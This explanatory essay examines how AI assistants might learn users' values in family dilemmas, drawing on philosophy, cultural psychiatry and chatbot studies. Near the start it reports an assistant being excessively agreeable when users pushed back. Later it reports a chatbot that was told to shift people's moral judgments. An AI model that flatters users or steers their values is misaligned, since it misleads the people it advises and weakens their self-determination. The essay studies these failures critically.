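Users can limit the harm from an assistant's mistake by correcting it, but objecting doesn't always get them better advice. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other kinds of personal guidance. Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, although Anthropic reports that newer versions do better. An eldest child who rejects the growth reply might therefore get instant agreement instead of the better account of their values that they need.

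A user who doesn't notice the mistake can't correct it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. The researchers then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two of the statements, and asked participants to read out their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. People with stronger views were more likely to notice, but participants still failed to correct 31% of the reversed answers at the ends of the scale. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a similar experiment in which voters corrected only 12% of the altered answers they had to explain, but the researchers had moved those answers only towards the middle of the scale.

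These participants thought they were looking at their own answers, so they had good reason to trust them. They were also discussing public issues, and people may know their feelings about their parents better than their views on email surveillance. The experiments are most relevant to assistants that remember earlier conversations. "You told me your career comes first" sounds like a record of what the user said, and an eldest child who once said something similar after a good day at work might accept it.

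People can also defer to an AI model that openly disagrees with them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that five of the 20 people who had chatted with the AI companion preferred its picture of their values to their own questionnaire answers. Some found its explanations so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. The AI may sometimes have been right, since one participant thought her own answers were too moderate because of a Korean habit of choosing the middle option. But a user's acceptance of an assistant's guess doesn't by itself show whether the assistant discovered an aim or suggested one.

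Phrasing the assistant's guess as a question makes it clearer that the user can disagree. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a question like "Are you afraid of losing yourself?" still suggests an answer.

### What is wrong with hiding an external critique?

An assistant doesn't have to limit itself to the user's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a conflict between three plausible ideas: that people have a reason to do something only if it serves one of their desires, that an act is wrong only if there is a reason not to do it, and that some acts are wrong whatever a person desires. The first two imply that someone with cruel enough desires does nothing wrong by acting on them. Many philosophers prefer to give up the first idea and accept that some reasons don't depend on what a person wants.

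Even Williams, who defended that link, thought it could be sensible to tell someone that they are being selfish, cruel or imprudent. Heidegren (2013) argues that external and internal critique can each be legitimate, depending on the circumstances. An assistant may tell the eldest, "I think it would be wrong to leave before your father has a carer," or "I think people should be free to build their own lives." Either way, the eldest can see whose value it is and argue with it.

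When an assistant presents the same value as the user's own, it says something false about the user and changes what the user can argue about. An eldest child can dispute the general claim that children should put their own lives first by citing their religion, their upbringing or their grandmother's example. If the assistant says "you want to put your own life first", the eldest has to examine their feelings instead, and may never notice that the assistant has taken a position. Barkin makes a similar point about cultural assumptions in a friendly conversation, which come across "less as a claim to be evaluated" than as something both sides already share.

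The falsehood may also make the advice persuasive. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), researchers repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy, and another group that they should be. The first group changed their behaviour considerably more. Persuading a child to be tidy is harmless, but the same method could work on an adult who hears several times that they are the kind of person who needs to grow.

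Appeals to values that people don't share can also backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an exploratory study in which 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, another to favour an increase, and the third neutrally. People tended to move towards the position of a chatbot that appealed to their values. But a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring an increase, became more committed to their original position. If family decisions work the same way, a growth reply might make a devoted eldest more determined to stay, even when going would be better for everyone.

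Users often act on the advice AI gives them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice.

The evidence is less clear on how long an assistant's influence on values lasts. In Rahman, Sadek and Desai's study of Americans who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot, the effect had almost disappeared by the next task. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from a chatbot instructed to push people away from their initial moral judgments. That study had only 53 participants, 47 of whom returned for the follow-up.

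If the influence lasts, a wrong guess can become true. Williams noted that Owen Wingrave's family might give him a wish for a military career through moving speeches alone, which is different from his working out that he had reason to join the army. An eldest child who takes the job after an assistant has talked them into ambition may later say sincerely that they always wanted it, so a user's satisfaction doesn't prove the original guess was right.

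People may also prefer advice that is open about where it comes from. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), researchers showed people first-person, AI-written versions of their own thoughts. Some found these intrusive because the AI didn't know enough about their lives to speak as them. They said a new perspective would be easier to accept from a voice that addressed them as "you". An assistant could tell the eldest, "Many people in your position would regret missing this chance. I don't know whether you would."

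## Should an adviser accept the duties a family or community expects?

An adviser shouldn't accept or dismiss a duty just because a family or community expects it. An assistant that tries to correct for an individualist leaning may go too far and side with the family against the person who asked for help.

The eldest child's dilemma doesn't show this danger well, because some eldest children would gladly stay with their parents. Two other users from Jeripity Venkata's audit are harder cases: the newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up a career she wants to keep, and the person facing an arranged marriage.

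If an assistant told the wife that in her culture a good marriage comes before a job, it would be attributing her husband's aim to her after she had said she didn't share it. She has probably heard his arguments already, and may have turned to a chatbot because nobody at home would take her side.

### Expected, endorsed or the only option

A person can endorse a duty, merely face other people's expectations, or come to accept a duty because they never had a real alternative. The table shows how each might look in the two dilemmas.

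| | Giving up the career | Accepting the match |
|---|---|---|
| The family expects it, but the person does not accept it | She would stop working only to end the arguments | The user would marry only because the parents insist |
| The person endorses it | She could keep her job but would rather run the household | The user could refuse but trusts the parents to choose well |
| The person accepts it because there was no alternative | Nobody nearby employs married women, and she has stopped wanting a job | The user has never known anyone refuse a match, and has stopped hoping for love |

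A wife who has stopped wanting a job she could never get may say she is happy at home, and mean it as sincerely as a wife who turned down a promotion. An adviser therefore can't tell from a wife's contentment whether she ever had a choice. Philosophers call wants like the first wife's adaptive preferences, because people have adapted what they want to what they can get.

### Wants shaped by deprivation

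In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while hers supported the children. She didn't complain about either arrangement, because she thought that was just how things were. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed with a violent husband for years. She knew the violence was bad but seems to have thought that women had to put up with it.

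Deprivation can even affect how people judge their own health. Nussbaum cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Yet widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that reported satisfaction is a poor basis for social policy.

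Nussbaum doesn't always object when people adjust what they want to what they can get. A short man who gives up his dream of playing professional basketball is probably better off for it. She thinks we need an account of what people have a right to expect in order to explain why Jayamma's acceptance is worse. She offers a list of central opportunities that includes health, bodily integrity, political liberty and property rights. In support of the list, she points out that women who have learned to read or to stand up to domestic violence don't want to go back.

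People may decline to use these opportunities. Nussbaum accepts that some women leave paid work for a traditional life at home and some return to wearing the veil. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. By this standard, an adviser has no reason to object if the wife wants to run the household, but should be concerned if she would never be able to work again.

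The main difficulty is that Nussbaum's list, more than how a preference was formed, determines whether the preference counts. She acknowledges that a habitual wish to have something on the list should count when a society chooses its basic principles, but an equally habitual wish to do without it should not. An accountant in Boston may want a career only because everyone around her has always expected one, yet few people would call her preference adaptive. An adviser who questions only the wants that support family duty is judging users by the adviser's own idea of a good life.

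Nussbaum defends the list by saying that people from many cultures have helped to shape it. She originally gave property rights little prominence, partly because she associated them with American opponents of redistribution, but changed her mind after finding how much women in India valued the right to own land. Her theory is meant to guide constitutions, so it is more useful for identifying the choices a state should protect than for advising a particular wife on which one to make.

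### Who speaks for the family?

In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that defenders of minority cultures pay too little attention to the home, where children learn their culture and where its rules often affect women most. She observed that male elites around the world often defend violations of women's rights by saying "But this is our culture". When a user says that "the family" expects her to stop working, an adviser should find out which relatives expect it and who would benefit.

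Even if the older women in a family agree with a duty, that doesn't settle whether an adviser should accept it. Okin, in *Susan Okin Responds*, suggests that a woman who has followed certain rules all her life may find them hard to question and may need to see younger women follow them too. Her standing in the community also depends partly on raising children who keep to their expected roles. Okin therefore wanted younger women to be able to speak for themselves, especially as they often disagree with one another.

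Giving up a career can also affect every later decision in a marriage. In a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin used the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how easily people can leave a situation affects how much say they have in it. She described a 73-year-old woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years and left her with no income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her, but the government overturned the judgment with a 1986 law.

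An adviser can mention this risk without suggesting that the wife ought to want a career. Even a devoted homemaker has good reason to keep her qualifications up to date and to keep some money in her own name.

Critics thought that Okin was too ready to judge other women's lives. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, called it patronising to explain women's disagreement with feminists as false consciousness, though he granted that people are often brainwashed. His example was Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show boys how they wished to be treated. An adviser who saw the headscarves only as obedience would have missed these aims.

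Okin maintained her position, writing that Orthodox Jewish women would be "seriously deluded" if they thought they had equal dignity with men in a religion whose men thank God every morning for not making them women. An adviser who told a user this would be offering external critique.

In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp objects that treating minority women as victims of their cultures hides the other forces that affect their lives. For example, a husband may want his wife at home because childcare would cost more than she earns. An adviser who blamed tradition would overlook a problem the couple might be able to solve.

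### Flourishing without independence

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks we can criticise adaptive preferences without treating the women who have them as unable to think for themselves. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa and Vietnam leave school because they can't make decisions or imagine expressing their own opinions. She says such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South.

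Khader calls her approach "deliberative perfectionism". It is perfectionist because it is based on a view of what is good for people, and deliberative because outsiders should work out with the people concerned what needs to change. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the approach is meant to help oppressed people flourish without denying their autonomy or ignoring their culture.

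Khader's standard is whether people are flourishing, not whether they are independent. Two wives, for example, might both have given up work and depend on their husbands for money. One has friends nearby, sees a doctor when she needs to and helps decide how the couple spend their income. The other has to ask for bus fare and has put off medical treatment for a year. They are equally dependent, but only the second wife's situation gives an adviser clear reason for concern.

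This approach needs an idea of flourishing that people from different cultures can share, but an idea vague enough for everyone to accept may not settle the hard cases. Most people agree that the untreated wife needs a doctor, but they are less likely to agree on whether a healthy, comfortable woman who trained as an engineer and now spends her days cooking for her in-laws is flourishing. Khader's approach also relies on people's deeply held desires to flourish. An assistant that told a user what she deeply desired would again be attributing an aim to her, and it might be wrong about what she would count as flourishing.

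### Bargaining within limits

Uma Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two stereotypes that distort discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" lives under restrictions entirely against her will, while the "dupe of patriarchy" accepts them so completely that she sees nothing wrong. Narayan thinks many women fit neither description. They know how a custom harms and benefits them, and they bargain for the best terms they can get. Often they have to accept or refuse the whole arrangement because they lack the power to keep only the parts they like.

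A user facing an arranged marriage may feel nothing for the proposed partner but want their parents' blessing, a home near their sister and an end to two years of awkward introductions. An assistant could help them negotiate, perhaps for several more meetings or a delay until after their exams. Only telling them to follow their heart would ignore most of what they are weighing.

However, a woman can bargain well and still end up with a bad deal. An adviser who is satisfied that she made the best of her options may not ask why she had so few. This problem is most serious in cases of domestic violence. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public attitudes, contrasts theories on which a woman who accepts abuse is irrational or lacks autonomy with theories on which acceptance can be a sound response to her alternatives. A mother who stays with a violent husband because she has nowhere to take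 her children may be reasoning well, but she still needs somewhere to go.

### Piety as agency

Many of the women Narayan has in mind would take a better deal if they could get one. In *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject*, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood (2006) writes about women in Egypt's Islamic revival for whom living piously was itself the aim. She argues that feminist scholars have tended to recognise women's agency only when it furthers their autonomy. Mahmood instead defines agency as a capacity for action that relations of subordination can help create. She compares it to the skill of a pianist, who must submit to years of disciplined practice to play well.

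A woman who cultivates modesty and patience may therefore be working hard to become the person she wants to be. If she gives up her career for this reason, an adviser who relies on the growth reply would misunderstand her, even though that reply is meant to defend personal growth.

A person can act with skill and purpose without being free. *Unfree Agents*, a reply to Mahmood, argues that we should clearly distinguish agency from freedom, so that we can recognise what people achieve under domination and still want to end that domination. An adviser can take a wife's devotion seriously and still ask what would happen if she changed her mind.

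### The connected critic

An adviser can often question a family's demands by drawing on the family's own tradition. Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, contrasts an imperial judge, who applies outside principles to a colony, with a "connected critic", who belongs to a society and argues from values its members share.

One of his examples is the biblical prophet Amos, who condemned merchants in ancient Israel for exploiting the poor. The merchants kept the Sabbath but could hardly wait for it to end so they could go back to cheating their customers. Amos reminded them of values they claimed to hold, which came from the story of God freeing their people from oppression in Egypt.

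Walzer thinks traditions usually contain ideas that dissenters can use, because people want to justify themselves to others. Rulers claim to serve the common interest, which gives their subjects a standard for criticising them. In the French Revolution, the middle classes demanded equality, mainly meaning equality before the law and careers open to talent. Later radicals used the same word to attack poverty.

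When a family gives a reason for a duty, the person expected to fulfill it can use that reason to challenge it. If parents say they arranged a match for their child's happiness, the child can reply that the marriage would make them miserable. If a husband says that marriage means making sacrifices for each other, his wife can ask what he plans to give up.

Traditional texts can also support dissent. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius tells a disciple that a son must argue with a father who is doing wrong, and that obedience alone doesn't make him a good son. According to a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or actions), Muhammad annulled the marriage of Khansa bint Khidam because her father had married her off against her will. A Muslim user could cite this story to persuade devout parents who would be unmoved by an appeal to self-fulfilment.

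Internal critique can also support the family's side. Suppose the user has long believed that parents choose partners more wisely than people in love do, but wants to refuse the match because friends at university laugh at arranged marriages. An adviser could ask whether the friends' opinion is a good reason to abandon that belief. People from individualist societies can hold values that support family duty too. An adviser might remind an American who prides himself on paying his own way that his parents postponed their retirement to pay for his degree.

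Walzer admits that nobody can settle arguments over interpretation for good. Amos and the priests he opposed could both cite texts, and a husband who wants obedience can probably find a text that demands it. If an assistant searches a tradition until it finds a passage that supports its own view, it is offering external critique presented as interpretation. Walzer thinks members of a culture should recognise themselves in a good interpretation of it, so an assistant should let the user judge whether an argument fits.

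An assistant doesn't belong to the user's family or faith, so it can't be a connected critic in Walzer's full sense. But the wife can be one, and an assistant can help her prepare to talk with her husband. Walzer acknowledges that small, embattled communities may offer dissenters fewer resources. Dissenters there may have to appeal to a wider tradition, as a critic of Amish society might appeal to Protestantism.

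### Users are not specimens of their country

An assistant that relies on a user's nationality can base its advice on the wrong tradition. Models often change their advice when users name a country, even though people in the same country can disagree sharply. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, an article on women who defend non-liberal values, points out that women in non-liberal countries are divided by ideology as well as by class and ethnicity. Some hold liberal and feminist views, while others defend traditional values.

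Stereotyping is especially harmful to dissenters. Suppose 90 of every 100 people in a country approve of arranged marriage and 10 object to it. If all 10 objectors ask an assistant about an unwanted match, but only 5 of the other 90 do, two thirds of the people asking will be objectors. Advice that follows the national majority would fail most of the people who receive it. It might also repeat what their relatives have already told them, that nobody from a good family refuses a match.

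Bhabha points out in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that liberalism is not so foreign to many formerly colonised peoples, and criticises Okin for leaving out debates among minority activists and intellectuals. An Indian woman who defends her career by appealing to individual rights may have learned to do so from her grandmother. An assistant that called this a Western idea would imply that her view wasn't really her own.

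Migrants may have even less in common with a national average. A woman who moved from Lahore to Manchester 30 years ago may keep customs that her cousins in Lahore have dropped, or she may have left to get away from those customs. Her daughter may want her parents to approve of her husband but have no say in her career. An adviser could not infer that combination from British or Pakistani averages.

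The mistake can also favour individualism. Parekh mentions university-educated white British women who converted to Islam partly because they found its view of women more satisfying. If one of them told an assistant only that she was British and thinking of leaving her job for her marriage, the assistant might assume her husband had pressured her.

### When to object openly

An adviser has good reason to object openly to a family's demands when they involve coercion, whatever the user's other values. In an arranged marriage, parents may propose a partner, but their child can refuse. A marriage is forced if the parents use violence, threats or confinement to prevent a refusal.

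Even strong defenders of minority cultures accept such limits. Parekh considers forced marriage evil on "any conceivable moral ground". In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas agrees with Okin that tolerance for cultural communities can conflict with women's interests. According to Parekh, Kukathas also thinks communities must allow dissenters to leave.

Walzer thinks outsiders can appeal to a minimal moral code against violence without first converting anyone to their own beliefs. He cites the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who argued in the 16th century that Spain had no right to enforce natural law in Central America but could protect people from human sacrifice. Vitoria pointed out that most victims died against their will. Walzer adds that Spanish missionaries' criticism of human sacrifice largely served to justify conquest. Advisers should therefore take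 care not to use protecting someone as an excuse to control their life.

If a user writes that her brothers are keeping her passport until she agrees to marry, an assistant should tell her plainly that nobody has the right to force her, and help her find people who can protect her. It doesn't need to work out how much she values obedience. It shouldn't urge her to confront her brothers, because that could put her in danger. She may also know that someone reads her messages.

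Families can put heavy pressure on someone without using force. A mother may say she will die of shame, or a father may threaten to stop paying for university. An adviser can still help the user weigh their parents' wishes against their own, but should be cautious about taking the user's agreement at face value. Nussbaum thinks people judge more reliably when they are free from intimidation and desperate need. A user who accepts a match the day after her father threatens to disown her may have agreed only out of fear.

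The same caution applies to the wife. If she says her husband will hit her if she goes back to work, an assistant should first help her get safe, and only later ask how she ranks her marriage and her career.

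## How can an assistant learn which commitments a user holds?

An assistant can probably learn a user's commitments best by asking a neutral question, stating what it has understood, and letting the user correct that before it criticises their plan. Much of the evidence comes from therapists and psychiatrists, who were advising people from unfamiliar cultures long before chatbots existed.

### Arguing from a client's own beliefs

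The psychologist Marwan Dwairy writes in *Culture Analysis and Metaphor Psychotherapy with Arab-Muslim Clients* (2009) that therapists who promote self-actualization can harm clients who depend on a strict family. A client who uncovers years of buried anger at their father may go home, start a fight with him and lose.

Dwairy's alternative, culture analysis, assumes that every culture contains conflicting values and that each person has adopted only some of them. The therapist looks for a belief that stops the client from meeting some need, then for another value in the same religion or family that would allow the client to meet that need. Once the client has accepted that value, the therapist and client can discuss the need itself. For example, if parents won't let their daughter go to university because they think Islam forbids it, the therapist can remind them that the Qur'an directs the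 faithful to read. A therapist can also use the method in the other direction, by reminding a self-centred client of what their tradition teaches about other people.

Dwairy had a client named Samer, a depressed 22-year-old carpenter who had started praying five times a day. When a friend turned down a trip and another driver dented his car, Samer concluded that God didn't love him. Dwairy, who is not a Muslim, asked whether Samer had overlooked the Qur'an's instruction to speak of God's grace. Samer agreed and began listing things he was thankful for.

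Samer also hated working for his father, but his family would have seen a job with a stranger as a betrayal. After long discussions in therapy, he went to work for an uncle who sold cars. Five months after therapy ended, he was satisfied with his life and still loyal to his parents, though more distant from them.

The uncle's business let Samer change his plan without giving up his commitment to the family. The eldest child with the job offer may have a similar option, such as a later start date or a post closer to home in the same company. An assistant that knows exactly what the eldest would regard as a betrayal is more likely to find such an option.

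Samer's recovery is weak evidence for culture analysis, because Dwairy also used other techniques with him and had no comparison group. Dwairy calls for randomized trials. His theory that people from collectivist cultures typically remain dependent on their families after adolescence is also too sweeping. The Middle Eastern groups in Vignoles and colleagues' survey combined close family ties with strong self-reliance.

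Letting the adviser choose which values to bring up creates another risk. Dwairy encourages therapists to use values that may help the client change, so a therapist could quote the client's scripture to promote the therapist's own idea of a good outcome. Samer knew his religion well enough to object. An assistant can quote almost any religious text fluently, often to users who know it less well, so it should ask whether they accept the passage and mention that others read it differently.

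### An interview about culture

Psychiatrists can learn how a patient sees a problem by using the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of standard questions in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The core version has 16 questions, including "What troubles you most about your problem?" In another, the interviewer tells the patient that people may describe a problem differently to family or friends, and asks how the patient would describe it to them. The interviewer also asks which parts of the patient's background or identity matter most to the patient.

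A psychiatrist can ask these questions without first deciding which culture the patient belongs to. The questions are useful even when the psychiatrist and patient come from the same place, because age, class, occupation and religion also affect care, as *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* points out.

An assistant could ask what the user tells their family about a choice and what they tell their friends. An eldest child might tell their parents that their job pays well, but tell a friend that they are desperate to leave or terrified of leaving. The difference would give the assistant something specific to ask about, though it wouldn't prove which reason was the real one.

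Patients seem to like the interview. In *Patients’ and clinicians’ experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues (2020) report that 114 patients in Sweden gave it an average rating of 8.3 out of 10. However, only half of the patients approached took part, and a high rating doesn't show that the interview revealed what mattered to them. The 15 clinicians rated its feasibility lower than patients did, at 0.58 compared with 1.07 on a scale from −2 to 2.

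European psychiatrists give a second reason for asking, which is that training in other cultures can produce stereotypes. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026), from the European Psychiatric Association, discusses this criticism and advises clinicians to treat patients as experts on their own experience. It cites a review of 37 training programmes, of which about 65% covered race or ethnicity but only 16% covered religion. A clinician with such training might know that a patient was Indonesian and never ask about her faith. The medical news site MDedge gives clinicians similar advice and suggests drawing a simple family tree with the patient. For the eldest child, the tree could show a cousin who lives two streets from the parents.

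### Does adapting therapy to culture work?

If therapists get better results when they adapt treatment to a client's culture, assistants might also do better by adapting to a user's culture. The largest effects come from comparisons with no treatment or with usual care, but those comparisons can't separate the benefit of the adaptation from the benefit of having therapy at all. The fairest test compares an adapted therapy with the standard version of the same therapy.

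*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not of European descent. On average, people who received culturally adapted programmes did better than all comparison groups combined by 0.67 standard deviations, and better than people who received unadapted versions of the same programme by 0.52. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the second figure means that the average person in an adapted programme did better than about 70% of people in the unadapted version.

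That is a substantial benefit, but only about ten of the studies (13%) made this direct comparison. Hall and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results may never have been published. Eleven earlier meta-analyses had reported effects ranging from almost none to large.

Later reviews haven't settled the question:

- *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* found an advantage of 0.62 standard deviations over all comparison groups, but only a small one over other active treatments.
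- *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Ethnically Diverse Populations* (2023) concluded that standard cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) generally works for ethnic minorities, and found "mixed support" for adapting it.
- *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* notes that only a handful of studies have found adapted CBT more effective than the standard kind.
- Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, combined 16 randomized trials. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.66, but its effect on depression was not statistically significant. Twelve of the trials compared it with usual care or a waiting list.

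A 2026 review of 41 earlier reviews had more favourable findings, according to Beck Institute's summary, *Culturally Adapted CBT Shows Superior Outcomes for Depression and Anxiety*. Adapted CBT did better than unadapted treatment for both conditions, although only eight of the 41 reviews reported an overall effect size. On average, each review described more than five kinds of adaptation, and no study has yet measured which help most.

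An assistant's developers therefore can't tell which part of the adaptation to copy. The most common changes were translation and communication style, which appeared in 33 reviews, but assistants already reply in the user's language. Therapists' use of the patient's own explanation of the illness, which appeared in 23 reviews, is closer to asking the eldest child what the decision means to them. These studies also measured symptoms, and a client can become less anxious without her therapist learning whether she puts her mother or her career first.

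### How people in three countries give advice

An assistant can adapt the form of its advice to a user's culture and still be wrong about the user's aims. In a study published in 2026, psychologists asked 180 people in the United States, China and India what they would tell a friend with a dilemma. In one story, the friend had seen a cousin's husband having an affair, and in the other, the friend was unhappy at work and had an offer from a less prestigious employer.

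Nearly everyone gave advice, but in different ways. Americans tended to say what they would do and then leave the decision to the friend. Chinese participants more often set out several options that depended on the circumstances, such as whether the cousin already knew. Indians usually told the friend what to do. When another 623 people chose between ready-made examples of the three styles, each group preferred the same style as before, and the researchers found the same pattern in 120 storybooks for young children.

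Participants in the three countries differed less in what they recommended, and most in each would tell the cousin and change jobs. Someone who says "You must take it" and someone who says "If I were you I'd take it, but you know best" both assume that the eldest child should go.

The psychologists attributed the American style to individualism, which they thought made people want to protect a friend's confidence. Their data don't fit this well, because the Americans who were more attached to their families cared more about boosting the friend's confidence. The participants were also choosing advice to give, and they might want something different if the problem were their own.

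In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 Americans and 540 people in mainland China imagined a friend advising them. Both groups thought the advice was better, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend had first offered emotional support and asked about the problem. An assistant that asks the eldest a question before advising would therefore be doing something people in both countries seem to welcome.

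### Country and language

An assistant may know the user's country before it asks anything. Tao and colleagues tested how much this helps in an early study of five GPT models, published in 2024. They told the models to answer survey questions as an average person from a particular country would, a method they called cultural prompting. With the newer models, this brought the answers closer to people's actual answers for most countries, but not all.

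Cultural prompting could be useful for simulating a national survey, but an adviser needs to know about one person. Germans, for example, are divided over whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, so even prompting that reproduced German opinion perfectly would give an assistant very little information about a particular German user.

Won and Hu showed that cultural prompting in English doesn't reliably reproduce what a model would write in the user's language. A country label can also make a model's guesses too traditional. Borah and colleagues found that several of the models they tested recommended local customs more often than people chose them.

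Human therapists make similar mistakes. In New Lines Magazine's *In Treatment Therapy in the Middle East Needs a Non-Western Approach*, one expert describes therapists who ignored domestic violence because they assumed it was part of the client's culture. An assistant that overcorrects for an American bias could make the same assumption and ignore the coercion of a user.

The language a user writes in is even weaker evidence of their commitments, but assistants sometimes answer differently because of it. This effect was clearest in Hindi in the 2026 audit of family dilemmas. A Hindi speaker who badly wants to leave home could therefore get less encouragement than if she had written in English.

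Developers can also collect people's preferences directly, as Zhang and colleagues did in five countries. Such data can help train a model to write a wider range of replies, so that an eldest child who asks for options gets different choices instead of five versions of "take the job". But a model that had learned what Indians generally prefer would still have to find out which commitments a particular Indian user holds.

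### What users have already said

A user's own words are better evidence of their commitments than their country is, because the words come from the person making the decision. If a wife writes that she wants to keep her job, an assistant doesn't need to guess her commitments from her nationality.

A user's words can still mislead the assistant. Dwairy describes two habits that he considers common among Arabs and Muslims. *Mosayara* means getting along with people by hiding one's real feelings, and *istighaba* means expressing those feelings when the people concerned are absent. A private chat with an assistant is a good place for *istighaba*. An eldest child who types "I'm sick of my parents" may be venting irritation they held back at dinner, with no wish to move away. A user could also practise *mosayara* with the assistant, by politely agreeing to a suggestion they don't intend to follow.

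People everywhere complain in private and agree out of politeness, so an assistant shouldn't apply these ideas only to users with Arabic names. It can treat a single angry or agreeable remark as uncertain evidence whoever wrote it.

Saved memory gives an assistant more text to work with, but that text may not be representative of the user's commitments. Suppose the eldest has spent a year using the assistant to improve their CV and practise for interviews. The record would contain 50 conversations about work and perhaps one about their parents, because work was what they needed help with. Even with a month of personal chats, the model that Yun and colleagues tested overestimated how much people valued self-direction.

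Memories also go out of date. The eldest may have written about promotion before their father became ill. An assistant could say, "In March you wrote that you wanted to run your own team by 35. Is that still true, and does it matter here?" This is safer than "You've told me your career comes first", which turns an old remark into a ranking. The question also shows users their original words, so they can correct the assistant if it has misremembered them.

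### What developers tell their models

In their published instructions, developers encourage models to look beyond the immediate request but leave them to decide how culture should affect their guesses. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' "long-term flourishing" and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. To help people without being paternalistic, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. That wisdom includes the *Analects* and American self-help books, whose advice for the eldest child would be quite different.

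The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user for more information. This rule is sensible for most requests but hard to apply to the eldest. A wrong assumption about the parents would harm a devoted child far more than an estranged one, and the assistant doesn't yet know which it is talking to.

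### A conversation with the eldest child

Suppose the assistant answers the eldest's message with two questions that don't mention duty, growth or a country: "What troubles you most about this decision? How would you explain it to your parents, and how would you explain it to a close friend?"

The eldest replies that they would tell their parents about the salary, but would tell a friend that they have wanted this kind of work for years and keep imagining their father falling with nobody there. They add that they plan to accept on Friday and arrange help after settling in.

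The assistant now says what it has heard: "It sounds as though you really want this work, and also want to look after your father yourself. I can't tell which you would give up last. Have I got any of that wrong?"

The eldest writes back, "It doesn't have to be me. But it has to be someone he knows. He won't let a stranger help him wash." The assistant had wrongly assumed that caring for a father meant being there in person. The eldest could go if someone else the father knows helps him.

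The assistant can then challenge the plan by saying, "You said the help has to come from someone your father knows. Your brother and sister can't manage alone, and nobody else has agreed yet. If you accept on Friday with a fixed start date, he may have to choose between a stranger and no help. Could you ask for a later date and speak to your relatives first?"

This is internal critique, because the eldest supplied the standard that the plan fails to meet. It also gives the relatives who insist on duty a way to help. The assistant has not decided whether the job or the father matters more. If no relative agrees to help, the eldest may still have to choose between them.

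The assistant may also have an opinion that the eldest's answers don't support. It could say, "This is my own view, and you may not share it, but I think it's unfair for one child to carry most of this because they were born first." An eldest who is proud of the role can reject that view without arguing about their own feelings.

If the eldest had said that their aunt's phone calls troubled them most and that their father had a neighbour he trusted, the assistant would have needed a different critique, because an appeal to the father's safety would have had little to do with their worries. The assistant might then have asked why they were still thinking of refusing.

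### The costs of asking

Asking questions takes time, and even professionals who think the questions are useful often skip them. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) describes a large Dutch mental health service that created an online course on the Cultural Formulation Interview, trained coaches for its teams and added the questions to its intake form. Staff still used the interview in only 13.2% of intakes.

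An assistant's user has even less reason to be patient. Someone who came for help with a resignation letter may close the window after the third question about their identity. Someone in danger needs practical help first. Some people find questions without advice upsetting. Samer was distressed when Dwairy didn't tell him what to do.

An assistant can reduce the delay by giving a provisional answer along with its question. It could tell the eldest, "If you'd be content as long as your parents had good care, I'd look into a later start date. If you want to be there yourself, I'd ask whether you could do the job remotely. Which is closer?" The eldest gets something useful at once and can correct the assistant in a single reply. This works less well if neither description fits, because people may pick the nearer of two options without mentioning a third. Adding "or is it something else?" helps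 a little.

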